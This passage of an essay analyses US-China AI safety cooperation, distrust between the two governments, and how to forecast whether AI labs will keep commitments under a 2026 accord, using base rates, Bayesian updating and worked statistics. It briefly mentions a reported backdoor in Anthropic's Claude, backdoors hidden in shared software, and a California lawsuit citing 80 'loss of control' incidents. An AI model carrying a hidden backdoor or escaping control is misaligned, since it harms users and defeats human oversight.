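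Sharing test methods can involve many activities, and their risks differ widely. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, and tests for biological or nuclear dangers can reveal what a government knows about those weapons.

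They conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals, though they do not claim that these are the best areas and leave the benefits of each for others to study. Their analysis helps to interpret Bessent's promise. The two governments could discuss when to test a model, how to record the results and what to report after an accident without revealing much. They could not easily exchange the tests of hacking ability that Trump ordered in June, because those are classified.

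Countries have shared safety technology with rivals before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The United States could share them without trusting the Soviet Union because it lost little whatever the Soviets did next.

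Joint limits are harder because a hidden breach could be decisive. If inspections cut the loss from 4 units to 1 by catching a breach early, the threshold in the example would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. Verification research may therefore be the most valuable of the low-trust steps. But Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often expose too much of the inspected country's military strength. An inspector in a data centre might similarly learn how to copy or attack the models there. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone will not be enough. Under Amodei's condition, democracies would slow down only by as much as they lead China. This would limit what democracies could lose but give China little reason to join.

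The Shenzhen understanding on military AI requires little trust, although it sounds like a joint limit. Neither country's military has announced a plan to let software launch a major operation by itself, "major" has no public definition, and nobody will check compliance. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that countries often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would do anyway. That warning also applies to the 2024 nuclear statement. Both agreements may discourage a dangerous practice before it starts, but they are weak evidence that either country would give up something it wants.

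Small steps might still lead to larger ones. George Chen, a consultant interviewed in Shenzhen by The Straits Times, suggested that starting with something easy, such as farm trade, could build "more mutual trust". By Kydd's reasoning, this works only if a government that planned to cheat would have been unwilling to take the easy step. For AI, buying soybeans or attending a dialogue does not meet that condition, but promptly admitting a serious AI accident might.

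### Is the distrust deserved?

American officials have grounds for suspicion. The Soviet Union hid a germ weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons, and China today is also hard for outsiders to observe. American authorities are investigating the alleged smuggling of restricted AI chips to China. In April the White House accused mainly Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026), the accusation appears to rest on American companies' suspicions about thousands of fake user accounts. The companies can see the accounts, but they also benefit if Washington restricts their competitors.

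China also has reasons to distrust the United States. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States announced its latest chip rules, which cover computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent openly says that American labs must stay ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a government working to hold back China's AI industry would propose limits that treated both countries equally.

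Most of this evidence shows rivalry rather than broken promises about AI safety. Washington announces its export controls publicly and never promised China the best chips. Smuggling breaks American law, but the smugglers may be private traders, and the Chinese government had made no AI commitment that distillation would violate. China's shortfall under the earlier trade deal is more relevant because it involved a promise, but anyone can look up a missed purchase target, unlike a secret breach.

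The strongest case that distrust feeds itself comes from each side's responses to the other's precautions. Xiao wrote in September that American officials were considering security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese government database had reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba had banned Claude internally. Xiao fears that such exchanges could undermine the dialogue. Chinese commentators say that chip controls only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, and Bessent himself reports few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy. If China came to rely on its own chips, American officials would know less about its computing power and have a new reason for suspicion.

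The controls can't be the whole explanation, because China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before the United States restricted them. Removing the controls might not restore trust either, since the policymakers in Lin and Ralston's experiment were unmoved by a Chinese concession. Xiao advised against new restrictions just before a dialogue, yet the November meeting went ahead three days after the chip rules. This is slight evidence against the idea that talks are fragile, though nobody knows whether the presidents would have agreed on more without the rules.

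If distrust partly sustains itself, a period of mutual restraint should produce some further restraint. The Busan deal was a limited test of this. The United States suspended an export control rule, China suspended its most severe controls on rare earths, and the two governments have since extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. They did this even though most experts in the CSIS survey did not think relations had become more stable. But rare earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated, and each government could bring back its controls as soon as the other did. Violations of an AI safety commitment would also be harder to detect, because a rival could train a dangerous model for months before anyone outside found out, while importers notice quickly when shipments stop.

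## Turning trust and other evidence into a forecast

The Busan truce and the pauses at American labs are too few, and too different from one another, to show how much weight a forecaster should give stated trust. A larger set of cases would still leave much uncertainty. Suppose a researcher measured how much each of the 16 companies in the 2023 White House study trusted the others, which nobody has done, and found a correlation of 0.5 between that trust and the company's compliance score. That correlation would be large, nearly twice the laboratory correlation for general trust, yet the true correlation could still be almost anything above zero.

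### What 16 companies can show

The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out the usual way to calculate this uncertainty. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the margin of error around a high one is lopsided. Fisher's method stretches the scale so that the margin is roughly symmetrical, then converts the ends back to correlations.

1. Convert the correlation: z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.5 / 0.5) = 0.549.
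2. Find the standard error, which depends only on the number of companies: 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √13 = 0.277.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way for a 95 per cent interval: 0.549 ± 0.544, or 0.006 to 1.093.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1), which gives 0.01 to 0.80.

Trust explains almost none of the variation in compliance at the bottom of that range and 64 per cent at the top. Narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 0.6 would require data from about 215 companies, far more than the number that build frontier models. The same correlation of 0.5, measured across only the six signatories of the White House Accord, would have an interval from −0.52 to 0.93.

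Statistically significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate the true correlation. With 16 companies, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more is statistically significant. If the true figure were 0.26, as in the laboratory, any study that reported a significant positive result would have overstated it by nearly a factor of two. Measurement error, by contrast, lowers the observed correlation. If the trust survey and the compliance scores each had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 30 per cent of the variation in each was noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would tend to appear as 0.35. Fisher's method also treats the companies as independent, which is doubtful when six of them belong to the same industry association.

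### Problems that more data would not solve

If a researcher measures trust after the deadline, cooperation may have produced the trust. A lab that has just seen its rival hire an auditor will say it trusts the rival more, and the survey will appear to predict something that had already happened. Similarly, raters who know that a company kept its word may read an old interview as warmer.

A shared interest can produce both trust and compliance. Imagine 100 companies, half of which sell to customers who demand safety. In that half, 80 per cent express trust in their rivals and 80 per cent comply. In the other half, both figures are 20 per cent. Within each half, trusting companies are no more likely to comply than distrustful ones. Yet across all 100, 68 per cent of the trusting companies comply and only 32 per cent of the others do. In this example, trust helps a forecaster predict compliance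 only if the forecaster doesn't know which companies have customers who demand safety.

Studying only companies that signed an agreement can even make trust appear to reduce compliance when it actually increases it. Suppose 100 companies are divided equally into four groups, according to whether they trust their rivals and whether they have an interest in safety. Of those with both trust and interest, 90 per cent would comply, compared with 80 per cent of those with only the interest, 50 per cent of those with only the trust and 10 per cent of those with neither. Overall, 70 per cent of trusting companies would comply, compared with 45 per cent of distrustful ones. But if the companies with neither refuse to sign, the remaining distrustful companies all have an interest in safety, and 80 per cent of them comply, compared with 70 per cent of trusting signatories.

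### A study that would answer the question

The researcher should list specific commitments with dates, including some expensive enough that companies are likely to break them. She should also track companies that refused to sign, since they may hire an auditor or delay a model's release anyway.

Before each deadline, decision-makers at every lab would privately estimate the chance that each rival will comply. At least two scorers who have not seen these estimates would then judge whether each commitment was met. Lab A's trust in its rivals would support the theory of trust thresholds if it predicted Lab A's own compliance. If it predicted the rivals' compliance, that would show only that Lab A is a good judge of them.

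To test whether trust improves prediction, the researcher registers two forecasts before the deadline. The first uses the company's record, the cost of complying, the penalties and how easily outsiders can check compliance. The second adds the trust estimates. Once the results are in, the researcher compares the forecasts' average Brier scores. If adding trust made no difference, Ehud Barak's view that interests and verification produce cooperation would look stronger. If it improved the forecasts, Larson and Rathbun would have better evidence for their view than a historical case can provide.

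Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that trust reduces the average Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18, and that the improvement varies between commitments with a standard deviation of 0.15. The researcher would need about 440 independent commitments for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The Accord offers 30 at most, five items for each of six companies, and a company that keeps one promise will probably keep others. If N results come in groups of m, and results in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

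N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the Accord's 30 results are worth 10. The researcher would therefore have to combine many agreements over several years, probably including some from other industries. Even then, she would learn whether trust helps to predict cooperation, not whether it causes it. To study cause, she could choose at random which labs get early proof that a rival has complied.

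### Choosing a base rate

Forecasters have to manage without that study because the Accord's first deadline is 31 December 2026. One of the milestones that CNA reported on 3 December is a signed contract with an external auditor. A forecaster might ask whether Company B, one of the six signatories, will have such a contract by 31 December, confirmed by both parties before the end of February 2027.

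A forecaster should start with a base rate, which is how often similar promises have been kept, and then consider what is particular to Company B. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a short training course in this habit and several others made volunteers' geopolitical forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate.

As an illustration, a forecast could start from 0.53, the average score that Wang and colleagues gave companies for the 2023 commitments. This is the chance that a randomly chosen company among their 16 had earned the point on a randomly chosen indicator among their 30. But the share of companies earning a point varied by indicator, from all of them for joining a forum to share information to none for helping citizens understand AI. Company B's hiring of an auditor would be a single formal act, rather like joining a forum, so 0.53 may be too low. The 2023 promises also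 had no deadlines, and a company that kept one without publishing evidence scored zero, so this average is only a rough estimate of the probability that a company will keep a promise with a deadline.

The starting estimate also depends on which companies are counted. Five of the Accord's six signatories were in the study (xAI was not), and they averaged 71 per cent. The ten companies outside the Frontier Model Forum averaged 41 per cent. A forecaster could defend starting from 0.71, but she should say why before looking at the evidence about Company B.

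Promises outside AI offer a check on these figures. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) examined more than 20,000 election pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries and found that many governing parties are highly likely to fulfil their pledges, while parties outside government are significantly less likely to do so. In *Party Mandates and Democracy*, Naurin and Royed conclude that governments act on a majority of pledges in most countries, most of the time. François Pétry and Benoît Collette put the average share of pledges fulfilled at 67 per cent in a 2009 review of earlier studies.

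A lab that promises to hire an auditor resembles a governing party, because it has the power to do what it promised. But the record on election pledges may make such promises look more reliable than they are. *The fulfillment of parties election pledges* (Thomson, 2016), which reports the same 12-country study, counts only commitments detailed enough for researchers to test, and parties also make vaguer ones. The Accord had few testable terms until December.

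Corporate climate targets are a closer comparison, since companies set them voluntarily and report on them themselves. In 2025 Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu traced the outcomes of emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. About 60 per cent of the companies met their targets and 9 per cent missed them. The other 31 per cent stopped reporting on them, and hardly anyone noticed. The true success rate was therefore between about 60 and 91 per cent, depending on how many of those companies met their targets.

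Most of these rates are well above one-half. A forecaster who starts from 10 per cent because "companies always break their promises", or from 99 per cent because Company B signed, would need to justify that starting point.

Other people's forecasts would be a useful comparison, but as of early December 2026 there appear to be no public forecasts of the Accord's milestones that give a probability and exact wording. The nearest equivalent is the Council on Foreign Relations survey of April to June 2026, whose respondents rated the coherence of AI governance in 2035 at an average of 32 out of 100. That rating cannot be scored against outcomes because it is not the probability of a particular event.

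### Updating on words and acts

Suppose that Company B's chief executive says in an interview that she trusts the other signatories to keep the Accord. Assume that 80 per cent of companies that will keep the promise make such a statement, and 70 per cent of those that will break it do too. The easiest way to update is with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The forecaster multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two percentages:

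(0.53 / 0.47) × (0.80 / 0.70) = 1.13 × 1.14 = 1.29.

Odds of 1.29 are a probability of 1.29 / 2.29, or 0.56. The interview has raised the estimate by 3 percentage points.

Company B has also delayed a profitable model for two months to finish safety work. If 60 per cent of keepers and 20 per cent of breakers would do something this costly, the ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3.87 and the probability to 0.79.

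All four percentages are assumptions, because nobody has counted how often companies that later broke a promise had made friendly remarks or delayed a model. The table shows how the final estimate of 0.79 changes if the forecaster moves one figure at a time by 10 percentage points.

| Assumption | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (53%) | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Keepers who make a warm statement (80%) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
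| Breakers who make a warm statement (70%) | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Keepers who take the costly step (60%) | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Breakers who take the costly step (20%) | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The estimate depends most on how often a company that is going to break its promise would take the costly step anyway, so that figure is the most useful one to research. If Company B delayed the model because it wasn't ready, or because lawyers insisted, many companies that go on to break their promises might have done the same. If 40 per cent of them would have, the final estimate falls to 0.66. The base rate affects the estimate nearly as much, and the interview hardly affects it.

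The interview has little effect on this forecast because we assumed that 80 per cent of keepers and 70 per cent of breakers would make the warm statement. If the figures were instead 79 and 21 per cent, matching the laboratory correlation of 0.58 between players' expectations and their cooperation, the interview alone would raise the estimate from 0.53 to 0.81. But those players were answering a researcher about a decision they were making at about the same time, whereas a chief executive is speaking to customers and regulators about a decision that others may make. A private answer to a well-designed questionnaire would deserve a ratio between 80:70 and 79:21.

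The calculation also treats the interview and the delay as independent, meaning that among keepers, and separately among breakers, companies that delay a model are no more likely than others to give a friendly interview. If every company that delays a model also gives a friendly interview about it, the interview adds no information and the estimate is 0.77. The error is small only because the interview was weak evidence.

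Independence matters more in a forecast about all six companies. If each had a 79 per cent chance of hiring an auditor and they decided independently, the chance that all six would hire one would be 0.79⁶, or 24 per cent. But they are responding to the same task force, and Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum. If they mostly succeed or fail together, the chance is much closer to 79 per cent.

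The forecaster should keep updating until the deadline, because the lack of an announcement is also evidence. Suppose half of the companies that comply would announce their auditor by 20 December, and none of the companies that break their commitment would. If a company has announced nothing by then, the odds that it will comply are halved, and the estimate drops from 0.79 to 0.66.

### Cost, penalties and verification

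The cost of compliance mainly affects which base rate to use. Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, so the best comparison is with other promises that are cheap to keep. A promise to delay a profitable model after a bad audit would need a base rate below 0.53, because that average includes promises companies had commercial reasons to keep, such as reporting what a model can do.

A penalty also changes the base rate, because it gives every signatory a reason to comply. If it persuaded half of the would-be breakers to comply, the base rate would rise from 0.53 to 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.77. The forecaster would then have to reconsider the other percentages, since the companies still willing to break the promise would be a more determined group.

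The Accord has no formal penalties, but labs face informal pressure. In October Trump's Super Intelligence Force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said 80 incidents had shown a "loss of control", ITPro reported. A company under this much scrutiny would not want to be the only signatory without an auditor, which is a reason to start above 0.53, though no data show how far above.

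Verification can deter a breach, and it also determines whether anyone will know the result. Suppose there is a 79 per cent chance that Company B hires an auditor, an 80 per cent chance that both parties would confirm a real contract, and a 25 per cent chance that a company without an auditor would admit having none. The scorer then has a 63 per cent chance of marking the item kept, 5 per cent broken and 32 per cent unknown. Forecasting whether Company B will hire an auditor is therefore different from forecasting whether the scorer will mark the item as kept, and only the second forecast is sure to be resolved.

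The wording of the promise can matter more than any of this. Desai warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. OpenAI has said that its November agreements with METR and three other evaluators support its commitments under the Accord, which thezvi considers plausible. But he says the agreements do not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

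A forecaster could reasonably give OpenAI a 95 per cent chance of having an external evaluator under contract on 31 December, and a 10 per cent chance of having given an external evaluator the same kind of access as an employee by then. Someone who forecast only whether OpenAI would "keep its promise on outside evaluation" could claim to have been right either way.

### When to leave stated trust out

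If the forecaster can't tell whether keepers or breakers are more likely to make a statement, she should ignore it. The warm interview is only slightly more useful than that. If she raised the breakers' figure from 70 to 80 per cent, the interview would be worthless as evidence, and at 90 per cent it would be a slight warning sign. On the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, Altman said that outside opinions on safety were "going to be increasingly important and valuable", according to Boise State Public Radio. He could have said this whether OpenAI was about to give the evaluators full access or almost none.

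Forecasters should also ignore stated trust when the speaker has no influence over the decision, or when the penalties are so heavy or the temptation so great that every company will behave the same way. A statement made after the outcome is known can't help predict it. If a lab has already acted on its trust, for example by giving a rival's researchers access to a model, forecasters should count that action instead of what the lab says about it.

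Some statements belong in the forecast, such as those that go against the interest of the speaker's company. For example, an executive might privately give a named rival a 30 per cent chance of meeting a deadline while her company's official line is that everyone will comply.

### Signs of a bad forecast

People who forecast without a base rate usually draw their conclusion directly from a quarrel or a handshake. Anyone who forecast from the quarrels between Altman and Amodei, for instance, needed to ask how often commercial rivals who dislike each other work together anyway. It helps to ask such a forecaster what probability she would have given before the latest news.

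Counting the same evidence twice is harder to spot, because one act often produces several headlines. In its October update, Anthropic presented METR's employee-like access alongside Amodei's September pledge and the Accord. A forecaster who treated the pledge, the access and the announcement as three costly signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would go from 0.56 to 0.97. Counting them as one signal gives 0.79. For the auditor milestone, even counting the access once may be a mistake. If METR qualifies as Anthropic's external auditor, its access is most of what the milestone requires, and the forecaster only has to judge whether the scorer will accept it.

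A forecast without a resolution date can't be proven wrong. For example, "The labs will submit to independent audits" is true if one of them finishes an audit in 2031. Adding a date shows how little the Accord requires, because the Accord sets no deadline for completing an audit. A more useful forecast would give the probability that Company B's auditor will publish a finding on at least one named safeguard by 30 June 2027, and name the person who decides whether the document counts.
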